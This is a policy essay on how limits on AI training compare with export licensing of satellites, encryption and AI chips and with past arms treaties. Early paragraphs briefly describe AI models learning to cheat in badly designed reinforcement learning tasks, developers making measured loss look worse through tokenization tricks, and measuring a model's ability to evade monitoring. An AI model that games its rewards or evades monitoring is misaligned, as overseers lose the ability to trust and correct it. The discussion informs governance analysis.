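If pretraining and reinforcement learning work best together, weaker pretraining makes reinforcement learning less valuable. For example, suppose revenue is 28.3 · (P · L)^(1/4), where P and L are spending on pretraining and reinforcement learning, all in billions of dollars. Without a limit, the developer again spends $50 billion on each. If pretraining is limited to $25 billion, the best L falls to about $40 billion, and total capability investment falls from $100 billion to about $65 billion. The same limit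 can therefore leave investment unchanged or cut it by about a third.

Judging by OpenAI's models, developers can replace pretraining to a considerable extent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they are uncertain how long reinforcement learning can keep improving models without better pretraining.

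Redirected spending could also be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models practice) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A model can learn to cheat if a badly designed task rewards cheating. Similarly, governments under arms treaties sometimes moved their spending to weapons the treaties didn't cover.

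Developers could also make the loss look worse than it should. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its measured loss is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one, such as an odd way of dividing text into tokens.

A limit could also delay the effects of investment instead of preventing them. Researchers could keep looking for better pretraining methods and save them until the limit rises. If one company then broke the agreement, it could catch up quickly, and others could steal the unused methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. They still support a perplexity limit on its own, because it would slow progress for a while and developers could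 add other limits later.

Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that the laws' compute thresholds miss some gains in capability, and the thresholds may now miss whole frontier models. According to Faisal, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of its most advanced, took less than 10^26 operations to train. If regulators count operations the same way, these models fall below the threshold in the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act. The laws would still cover Anthropic if it had trained even one model above the threshold. There is no evidence that the company stayed below it to avoid regulation, and better training methods are enough to explain the low figures.

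Kaplan would combine several measures, so that a developer couldn't escape them all by changing how it trains its models. The measures include a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. This approach would make it harder for developers to shift spending to a kind of capability that isn't measured, but they would have to agree on several limits when they haven't yet agreed on one.

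## What export licensing did to satellites, encryption and AI chips

Export licensing lets a government decide which foreigners may buy a product. By refusing licenses, the government can keep a military or intelligence advantage over a rival. But refusals also shrink the seller's market and give foreign companies a reason to build the product themselves, which can reduce that advantage.

Debates about export controls often confuse three outcomes: investment by the licensed seller, investment by the country denied access, and the size of the seller's lead over that country's industry. A seller can increase its research spending and still lose its lead if the other country's industry improves faster.

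Suppose a country makes chips that are six years behind American ones. As long as it can buy American chips, its army uses the latest technology, but its own chipmakers have few customers and stay six years behind. If the United States refuses licenses, the army falls six years behind at once. Local buyers then have to buy local chips, and their money helps the industry narrow the gap by half a year every year. After four years the American lead is down to four years, and after twelve it is gone. By then the United States can also no longer threaten to cut off supplies. If lost sales also slow American research by a tenth of a year annually, the lead lasts only ten years.

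The example assumes that the local industry would have made no progress without the refusal. If it was already closing 0.4 years of the gap every year, the refusal speeds it up only slightly, and the United States loses much less from it. A government that fears a war within three years may be willing to accept a lead that disappears in twelve years.

### Commercial satellites

Until 1992, the State Department controlled all satellite exports as munitions, according to The Space Review. Its rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), also cover missiles and fighter jets. During the 1990s, control of commercial satellite exports moved to the Commerce Department, which licenses dual-use goods. Congress returned control to the State Department after a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough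 for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

The change took effect in March 1999. American manufacturers won 75 percent of the world's contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999, but 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000, according to Via Satellite (2000). The industry's trade association said the share fell from 75 to 45 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000). Breaking Defense cites a later CSIS estimate that the share fell from about 70 percent to less than 30 percent by 2008.

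People disagree about how much of this the controls caused. *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* (Los Angeles Times) reports that the State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites. The early figures are weak evidence because satellite makers win few contracts. If the world orders 25 large satellites a year, five orders that go to Europe instead of California lower the American share by 20 percentage points. The decline to 2008 lasted too long to be bad luck, but European makers could also have improved over that time for other reasons.

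Estimates of the lost money differ even more. The Aerospace Industries Association put lost manufacturing revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. The Space Review put the loss to the American economy at $1.5 billion to $3 billion, but seems to have counted only a few orders that went to foreign suppliers.

Individual purchases are better evidence of what export rules caused. In 2003, the satellite operator Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of its traditional builder, Lockheed Martin. The Space Review attributes the switch mainly to fear of American export rules. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR Free* reports that some European companies advertised satellites as free of ITAR controls, and that then-Defense Secretary Robert Gates complained in 2010 that this drew away scientists and engineers as well as customers.

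A satellite without American parts could also fly on a Chinese rocket. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* describes one that the European operator Eutelsat planned to launch that way in 2010. China's bid for the launch was as much as 40 percent below Western competitors' bids. The American rules kept American satellites off Chinese rockets but also encouraged European companies to build satellites that China could launch. Meanwhile, China developed its own satellite platform and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

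Congress allowed a reform in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list the following year. Sixteen critical technologies stayed on the munitions list, according to a space industry survey by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). William Reinsch, a former head of export administration who by then led a trade group, had predicted in 2011 that the lost market share would not return. There is good reason to expect this, because a European company that has paid to replace American parts has little to gain from putting them back, especially if Congress could change its mind again.

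These sales and jobs figures show that the licensed sellers lost business and that foreigners built substitutes, but they don't show whether American satellite makers invested less in new technology.

### Encryption

The encryption controls of the 1990s were meant instead to help American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages, so the agencies benefited when foreigners used weak American products. When a foreigner switched to a strong product from another country, an American company lost a sale, and the agencies may also have lost a source of information.

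Until late 1996, the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Software companies could easily export mass-market products only if the keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tries a billion keys a second can go through every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but it would need more than two years for 56-bit keys and far longer than the age of the universe for 128-bit keys.

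Companies therefore made weaker versions for export. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995, a French researcher used idle computers to break a message protected by the export version in about eight days. Lotus gave foreign users of its Notes software 64-bit keys but let the National Security Agency recover 24 of the bits, so the agency had only 40 left to guess. Few foreign banks or governments would choose such a product if they knew about the agency's access and had an alternative.

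They soon had many alternatives. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. The count did not measure sales, and many of the products were themselves weak. But a foreign company needed only published mathematics and a few good programmers to make a strong one. A 1996 National Academies report on cryptography had already considered the risk that export controls would "stimulate the growth of significant foreign competition" (quoted in Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*).

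The government relaxed its rules on encryption exports in steps. In 1996, it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Two years later, a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. From January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a government review.

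Industry groups campaigning against the controls had predicted tens of billions of dollars in lost sales, but the rules changed before anyone could test the forecasts. The controls probably delayed the use of strong encryption, since so many foreigners used American software. They also weakened security at home, because many websites kept supporting the old export-grade keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

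### The licenses for AI chips

A country can't replace foreign suppliers of advanced chips as quickly as encryption users replaced theirs, because building the chips takes factories, lithography machines and fast memory as well as good programmers.

In October 2022, the United States began requiring licenses for sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by making export versions of its chips, as software companies had done with their products. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on one of these chips, the H800, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

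In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licenses for the H200, a more powerful but no longer leading Nvidia chip, and began deciding case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists three conditions: shipments to China couldn't exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government charged a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers. The Chinese government, which wanted them to use domestic chips, then held up the imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November.

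Nvidia stopped shipping these chips that month without giving a reason. Licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion in its latest quarter, about 2 percent of revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The United States still bans exports of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China. President Trump has suggested that China might get Blackwell in two or three years, once it is no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

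Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting them in Southeast Asia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A rule that BIS released on 16 November requires a license to supply any data center in the world that gives companies based in China access to more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 H200s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can cover chips already installed in a data center that later starts serving such customers.

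The investment bank Jefferies forecast that this rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects to lose nothing, because it has a backlog of orders for its newest chips. They could both be right about Chinese demand, because a company that can sell every chip it makes can sell the chips it can't sell to China to someone else. Its reasons to invest hardly change until supply catches up with demand, when it starts to lose revenue.

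### Research spending by American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 New York Fed paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, revised in 2025, is the most careful study of American suppliers. It matches the dates on which the government added Chinese companies to its export control lists with supply chain data showing which American companies sold to them. Its share price analysis covers 156 suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after a listing, the average supplier's shares fell 2.5 percent more than a standard market model predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost about $130 billion.

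Crosignani and colleagues compared these suppliers with similarly sized exporters to China in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to the comparison group. They also dropped Chinese customers who weren't on any list, perhaps fearing that those customers would resell the goods, and didn't find enough new customers elsewhere. Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

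The comparison largely rules out the explanation that tariffs or a weak Chinese economy hurt all exporters. The main analysis may exaggerate the business losses because it leaves out 17 suppliers whose shares fell more at a later listing than at the first, on the grounds that the first had barely affected them. Including them gave similar but less precise results. The bigger limitation is that the study didn't measure research spending, so it can't show whether controls make American companies innovate less.

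CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared research spending at the 30 companies in a leading semiconductor share index, using their earnings calls to sort them by whether the controls had affected them. Companies affected by the October 2022 controls spent 68 percent more on research in the following two years than in the two years before, while spending at unaffected companies rose 27 percent. After the 2019 restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei, both groups raised spending by about 30 percent.

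The controls almost certainly didn't cause the extra growth. They targeted AI chips just as demand for them took off, so the affected companies were the ones with the most to gain from the boom. New government subsidies may have helped as well. Without the controls, the 68 percent might have been 75 or 80. Still, the study shows that the controls didn't stop these companies from greatly increasing their research.

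Predictions of harm are based on the size of the market. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, used an economic model to predict that lost Chinese sales would reduce chipmakers' revenue, research and employment. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier formula, where losing 2 percent of revenue at every level of spending cuts the best K by about 4 percent. This reasoning assumes that other customers don't replace the lost sales, which wasn't true of Nvidia while it had a backlog.

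Smaller exporters may fare worse than Nvidia. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) studied the controls the United States placed on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected American companies also exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries and had lower average payrolls. Basker and Kamal found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more companies now face these effects.

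### Investment and substitution in China

Liu and colleagues studied how Chinese companies reacted to an older rule. In 2006, the United States proposed to control exports of 77 categories of dual-use goods to China. It dropped 18 of them after a review, and the final rule took effect in 2007. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones:

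| Change relative to the comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled goods imported from the United States | −89.5% |
| Value of controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of the goods | +361% |

The controls therefore denied China the goods, since other countries didn't replace the American supply, and they also increased research in China. The comparison isn't perfect, because the United States dropped goods partly for having little military use or being easy to buy elsewhere, so Beijing may have been investing heavily in the militarily useful goods anyway. But state-owned companies, which such a program would probably have favored, didn't account for the increase. The 361 percent figure could also represent a small number of new patents if suppliers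 had held few related ones before.

Companies can increase their research even when their business is doing badly. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) studied Chinese companies on the U.S. Entity List, which requires a license for most sales to them. It found that listing cut their revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, but didn't significantly affect their solvency. The data couldn't show whether some of the lost business moved to related companies that weren't on the list.

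Albertson and colleagues also cite several papers in which listed companies filed more patents or raised their research intensity. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise even when a company spends less on research. If revenue falls by 58 percent and research spending falls by 30 percent, research intensity rises by 67 percent.

China's state-led investment in chips began before 2022, so the American controls can't be the only reason for it, though they strengthened the case for it. In May 2024, China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry, the third such round in a decade, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. The fund is smaller than Nvidia's profit in its latest quarter, $65.3 billion. Private companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, are also developing their own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's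 *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026), but there is no reliable total for what they spend.

Chinese chips are clearly replacing Nvidia's in China, but sources differ on how fast. Tom's Hardware reports estimates from Bernstein, TrendForce and the Chinese outlet Guancha, and The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) gives a figure from the research company IDC.

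| Share of China's AI chip market | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, according to Bernstein | 66% | 40% | 8% (forecast) |
| Nvidia, according to Guancha | | 55% | |
| Nvidia, according to IDC | | | 34% (first half) |
| Chinese makers, according to TrendForce | | 45% | nearly 90% (forecast) |

Some of the estimates cover only high-end chips, and smuggled chips may explain part of the gap between IDC's estimate and the others. Beijing's import limits also reduced Nvidia's share, so American licensing was not the only cause.

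Other foreign suppliers also gained. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that American chip exports fell after the controls, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. A control that only one country applies can thus lead the denied country to build its factories with equipment from other countries.

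### How much of the lead is left

A chip maker's market share is a poor measure of strategic advantage. IDC's figures imply that total shipments of AI chips in China rose by about 5 percent in the year to the first half of 2026, even though Nvidia's fell by 44 percent. But if each Nvidia chip has twice the computing power of the chip that replaces it, the total computing power shipped fell by about 14 percent. Chinese companies could have made up some of that loss by renting chips abroad.

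Nvidia still dominates the training of frontier models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Chinese makers are strongest in chips for narrower tasks, such as running trained models. Most customers buy chips for these tasks, though, and the revenue can pay for better training chips later.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that the lead is unlikely to last because export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run, citing China's progress in memory chips and Huawei's designs. Past cases are a poor guide to how long the spread takes, however. Satellite customers had alternatives within a few years and encryption users almost at once, while China remains behind in AI chips four years after the controls began.

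The lead in models is smaller than the lead in chips. ChinaTalk estimates it at six to seven months, and it is that short partly because Chinese developers learn from American models, which they can do without American chips. The controls may still have kept the lead from disappearing, since Chinese developers would have had more computing power without them. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the lead would have been without the controls.

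### When government orders can replace lost sales

A government that stops a company from selling abroad, or from selling commercially at all, may itself buy more from that company. According to Breaking Defense, the American space industry survived almost entirely on military purchases after 1999. This was possible for satellites because the armed forces needed many of them and could pay high prices.

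Military orders kept the factories open but didn't bring back the benefits of a larger market. Suppose designing a new satellite costs $300 million and the maker sells ten, so it must recover $30 million from each sale. If four foreign orders disappear, it must recover $50 million from each of the remaining six. The government then pays more for the same satellite, or the maker spends less on the next design. The Pentagon was concerned enough about the industry's health to order a study, BIS's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007).

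Government orders couldn't have done the same for encryption software. Browser makers needed millions of users, and no army needs that many browsers.

Frontier AI looks more like the browser market, because the government would have to increase its small purchases more than thirtyfold to replace Anthropic's foreign customers. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) used a survey and interviews with people at AI companies and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its slow and rigid contracts. It also notes that commercial companies pay for most AI development, whereas governments paid for most earlier military technologies.

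A fairly small government order can persuade a developer to spend at once when it is unsure of getting a commercial license. In the earlier example of a $10 billion model with a 50 percent chance of a license, spending at once was worth $3 billion and waiting a year was worth $5 billion. Suppose an intelligence agency promises to pay $4 billion for the model if the government refuses the commercial license. Spending at once is then worth $5 billion, the same as waiting, and with any larger promise the developer should spend at once.

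The effect on the size of the project depends on what the agency pays for. A fixed payment for any model that meets a minimum standard reduces the project's financial risk but gives the developer no reason to spend more on capability. Paying more for a better model does. But the agency may want different improvements than commercial customers do, such as models that run on isolated military networks, and its secrecy requirements may prevent the developer from using what it learns in other products.

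A developer that depends on one buyer also takes on a new risk. A company with no commercial business to fall back on might not have survived an order like the one against Anthropic in February.

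## How arms treaties changed weapons spending

Makers of major weapons always depend on their own government, because they can't lawfully sell a battleship or a nuclear missile to the public. Their revenue comes from that government's orders and the foreign sales it allows. If a treaty makes governments stop ordering a weapon, R(K) in the earlier formula falls to zero for every lawful producer, however good the weapon is.

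Governments value weapons mainly for the advantage they give over a rival. If two countries have ten battleships each and both scrap five, neither falls behind and both save money. That makes a shared limit attractive, like the shared cap in the contest model. But each government can gain an advantage by building weapons the limit doesn't cover, or by cheating.

A limit can therefore change total military spending in several ways at once:

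change in total spending = −S + m · S + B + D

An arms treaty can lower or raise a government's total spending, depending partly on how much of the savings it moves to other weapons. For example, a government might save $10 billion on the restricted weapon, promise $3 billion in extra spending at home to win support for the treaty, and spend $1 billion on inspections and destruction. If it moves 50 percent of the savings to other weapons, total spending falls by $1 billion. If it moves 70 percent, total spending rises by $1 billion. Military capability may not change in line with spending, because the substitute may be better or worse value than the weapon it replaces.

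### From battleships to cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large battle fleets. Japan's naval budget rose nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, according to Costlow. In February 1922, the three countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers but not the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*.

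US Navy spending fell from about $650 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 1921 to $333 million two years later. The treaty was only one reason for the drop. More than half of it had come by June 1922, four months after the signing, and much of it was ordinary demobilization after the war. Britain was also cutting back because it was short of money. Its output fell by 9.7 percent in 1921, and even newspapers that usually supported the navy wanted deep cuts, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Since 1919, the British government had told its armed forces to plan on no major war for ten years.

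Many of the ships the navies gave up were also of little use. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* counts 28 old American battleships, 13 Japanese and 30 British, and notes that Britain had disposed of about two dozen before it signed.

Without the treaty, naval spending would probably still have fallen in 1922, but it might have recovered sooner. British leaders feared that the American building program would force them into "overwhelming expenditure". Once they knew the Americans would stop building warships, they could stop too. Naval Gazing (2018), a specialist blog, credits the treaty with ending the race and cutting spending on warships.

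Some of the money saved on battleships went to cruisers. The treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and navies soon built to those limits. Congress authorized eight cruisers in 1924 and another fifteen in 1929. But US Navy spending rose only from $313 million in fiscal 1926 to $374 million in fiscal 1930, so the new cruisers used up just part of the country's savings. In 1930, the three largest naval powers agreed to limit the tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

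Naval Gazing argues that the treaty gave Japan a larger share of tonnage than its economy could have sustained in an open race, even before counting Japan's extensive cheating. The treaty therefore let Japan spend less and still have a stronger navy relative to the American one than it would have had without the treaty.

### From missiles to warheads

SALT I, the first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear missiles, had a similar gap. The treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, froze the number of missile launchers for five years but didn't limit warheads. The United States was already fitting its missiles with MIRVs, sets of warheads that separate in flight and hit different targets. According to a White House letter cited in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), the United States had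 about 5,900 warheads on 1,710 missiles, or about 3.5 per missile, compared with 3,700 Soviet warheads.

American officials had foreseen the gap. In 1969, Gerard Smith, who led the US arms control agency, warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The State Department and White House science advisers thought that American intelligence could verify a MIRV ban without inspectors in the Soviet Union.

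Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to keep the American lead in MIRVs. To satisfy Congress, they offered to ban testing and deployment but not production, and they added on-site inspections, which they expected the Soviets to reject. The Soviets, who hadn't yet tested MIRVs, proposed banning production and deployment but not testing. Each side's offer would have stopped the work the other most needed to do, which was testing for the Soviets and production for the Americans.

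The lead didn't last. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. The added firepower didn't clearly make either country safer, because an attacker could now destroy several warheads by hitting one missile, which gave each side more reason to strike first in a crisis.

American MIRV tests began in 1968, before the SALT I talks, so the agreement didn't start this competition. It also didn't save the United States much money. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points for defending the agreement, conceded that the country had "no ongoing program but MIRV" for offensive weapons and didn't intend to build more land-based missiles. The freeze probably had more effect on the Soviet Union, which was deploying some 200 land-based missiles a year, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation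 Treaty I*. At that rate it would have added 1,000 over the life of the agreement, though it may have planned to stop earlier.

The companion Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did more to reduce spending on the weapon it covered. It allowed each side 200 interceptors, later 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The United States finished only one site, in North Dakota, and closed it in 1976 after a few months. Congress had doubted the system's value for years and might have closed the site without the treaty, but the treaty made closing it easier because it also barred the Soviets from building a national defense.

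### Money in exchange for restraint

An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so a few doubtful senators can ask for a lot in return for their votes. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia, 2009) describes how this worked for nuclear tests. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, made their support conditional on four "safeguards": an aggressive program of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, facilities for quickly resuming atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries. President Kennedy promised all four in a letter to Senate leaders, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

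The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it also helped weapons development by making underground tests routine, according to the National Security Archive. The United States carried out a little over 300 tests in the 18 years before the treaty and about 700, all underground, in the 29 years after it, so the yearly average rose from about 17 to 24.

In 1971, a Pentagon official told Congress that without the tests the military had secured in 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. These were the missiles that carried MIRVs, so the tests had helped to develop the weapons that SALT I left unlimited.

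It is hard to say how much of this work the safeguards caused. Without the treaty, the United States would presumably have tested both underground and in the atmosphere. The weapons laboratories had even added staff during an informal pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, according to a speech in the 1963 Senate debate, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In 1976, President Ford relaxed one promised safeguard, the expensive requirement to be ready for atmospheric tests, and in 1993 Congress banned spending on it.

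The United States also stopped underground tests in 1992. Congress then set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses computer simulations, lasers and laboratory experiments to check that old warheads still work. President Clinton made the program a condition of his support for a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The Senate rejected that treaty in 1999, but the program continued.

Congress gave the Energy Department $68.9 billion for all its nuclear weapons work between fiscal 1996 and 2008, or about $5.3 billion a year. Appropriations grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year between 1997 and 2008. The total overstates the cost of ending nuclear testing because it includes factories that the country would have needed anyway. Spending on nuclear explosions fell to zero while the overall budget grew. Critics still thought the budget was too small, pointing to decaying factories and a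 loss of experienced weapons designers.

### The price of New START

The costs of the bargain over New START, a treaty that Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, are better documented. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, down from about 12,000 at the height of the Cold War, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). It didn't require either country to destroy any warheads, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward* pointed out.

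Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, wanted a stronger commitment to modernizing American nuclear weapons. He denied setting a price but said modernization could cost up to $10 billion more than Obama had pledged, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010). In May 2010, the administration planned to spend $80 billion over ten years on warheads and the plants and laboratories that support them. By November it had raised the figure to more than $85 billion.

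Senator Lamar Alexander told the Senate that he would vote for the treaty partly because of this plan. Without the plan, he said, a smaller arsenal might amount to "a collection of wet matches". The Congressional Record (2010) includes both his speech and Obama's letter of commitment. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

The extra $5 billion is a reasonable minimum estimate of the spending that ratification added. The maximum is about $21 billion, assuming the budget would otherwise have stayed at its 2010 level of $6.4 billion a year, or $64 billion over ten years. The true figure is probably well below that maximum, because the administration had asked for an increase of nearly 10 percent before the treaty was signed, and the weapons plants needed repairs anyway.

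Congress didn't keep to the plan. According to *New START and Nuclear Modernization Funding* (Reif, 2013), House Republicans led cuts to the weapons budget in 2011 and 2012, and the administration delayed a new plutonium facility by at least five years. The request for 2014 was about $7.9 billion, roughly $500 million below the 2010 projection. But in 2020 Congress provided about $12.5 billion, when the plan had called for at most $9.8 billion.

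The regular weapons budget reached $20.4 billion by fiscal 2026, according to NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the budget request of the agency that maintains American warheads. That was about twice the 2010 level after inflation. Rising construction costs, new warhead programs and worse relations with Russia and China all contributed, so a deal made in 2010 does not explain the whole increase.

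New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two months later, the agency asked for $27.4 billion for 2027, 35 percent more than in 2026. The increase is about 13 percent if the 2026 figure includes the $3.9 billion that Congress had added in a separate law. Planning for many of these programs began years before the treaty ended, so the request is weak evidence of what the loss of the limits will cost.

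### A banned program that grew

The Soviet Union responded to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention by secretly expanding its germ weapons program. The convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but set up no inspection system. Soon after signing it, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to do civilian work on vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat and military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

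In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the size of the program only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. No reliable record of its budget exists, but the growth in staff and factories leaves little doubt that investment rose after the ban.

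A simple calculation shows why a government might take the risk. Let G be the gain from a secret program, q the chance of exposure and L the loss if other countries find out. Cheating pays if

G > q · L

If a country gains 10 from cheating on an arms treaty and loses 50 if it is caught, cheating is worthwhile as long as the chance of exposure is below 20 percent. Satellites can photograph a new missile silo, so the chance of exposure is close to 100 percent, but they can't tell whether a fermentation tank inside a factory holds vaccine or anthrax.

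A ban can also make cheating more valuable. A secret biological weapons program might be worth only 6 if a rival keeps its own weapons, and cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 12 percent. The same program is worth 10 once the rival disarms. But Soviet leaders seem to have suspected that the United States was also cheating, which would have given them a different reason to continue their program.

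The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades and might have expanded its program even without the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, especially as genetic engineering opened new possibilities. The convention also doesn't explain why the United States stopped its program, since Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because the country had nuclear ones.

Nuclear inspections show a similar difference between weak and strong checks. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. The strongest systems have no known major failures and detected the few serious attempts at cheating on record, although a successful violation would not appear in that record.

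### Destroying chemical weapons

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is the best example of a large and lasting reduction. It banned production and possession, set deadlines for destroying existing stocks, and created an international agency whose inspectors watch the destruction and visit ordinary chemical plants. Member countries have destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents they declared. Russia finished destroying its declared stock of about 40,000 tonnes in 2017, and the United States finished destroying its almost 28,000 tonnes in 2023.

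Destroying the weapons cost far more than keeping them. In 1985, the US Army expected to destroy its stockpile for about $1.7 billion. It eventually cost around $40 billion, or about $1.4 million a tonne, partly because communities near the storage sites objected to incinerators and Congress paid for other methods. In the formula for total spending, D was larger than S for decades, even though production had stopped and the stockpile was shrinking.

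The United States might have destroyed most of its chemical weapons even without the convention. Congress had ordered the destruction of older weapons in 1985, as part of a deal that let the army buy newer ones, and production of the newer ones ended in 1990. The convention probably mattered more in Russia, which was short of money in the 1990s. Other countries helped pay for Russia's destruction plants, and the United States alone spent about $1 billion on one of them. These countries would have had less reason to pay if Russia had been free to make new weapons.

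Inspection didn't prevent every violation. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks after it joined. In 2018, less than a year after Russia declared its stock destroyed, attackers used a Russian-developed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. A small laboratory can make enough poison for an assassination, but preparing for a chemical war takes factories, storage sites and trained troops, which are much harder to hide.

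### Landmines and cluster bombs

The treaties against antipersonnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) affected companies more directly. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, some of which explode only later, when a civilian finds them. Neither treaty has a standing body of inspectors, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined either one.

More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and about 40 of them have stopped. Treaty members have destroyed over 55 million mines. Companies had little to lose, because a simple mine can cost as little as $3. At that price, selling ten million mines would bring in $30 million, which is tiny for a large arms company.

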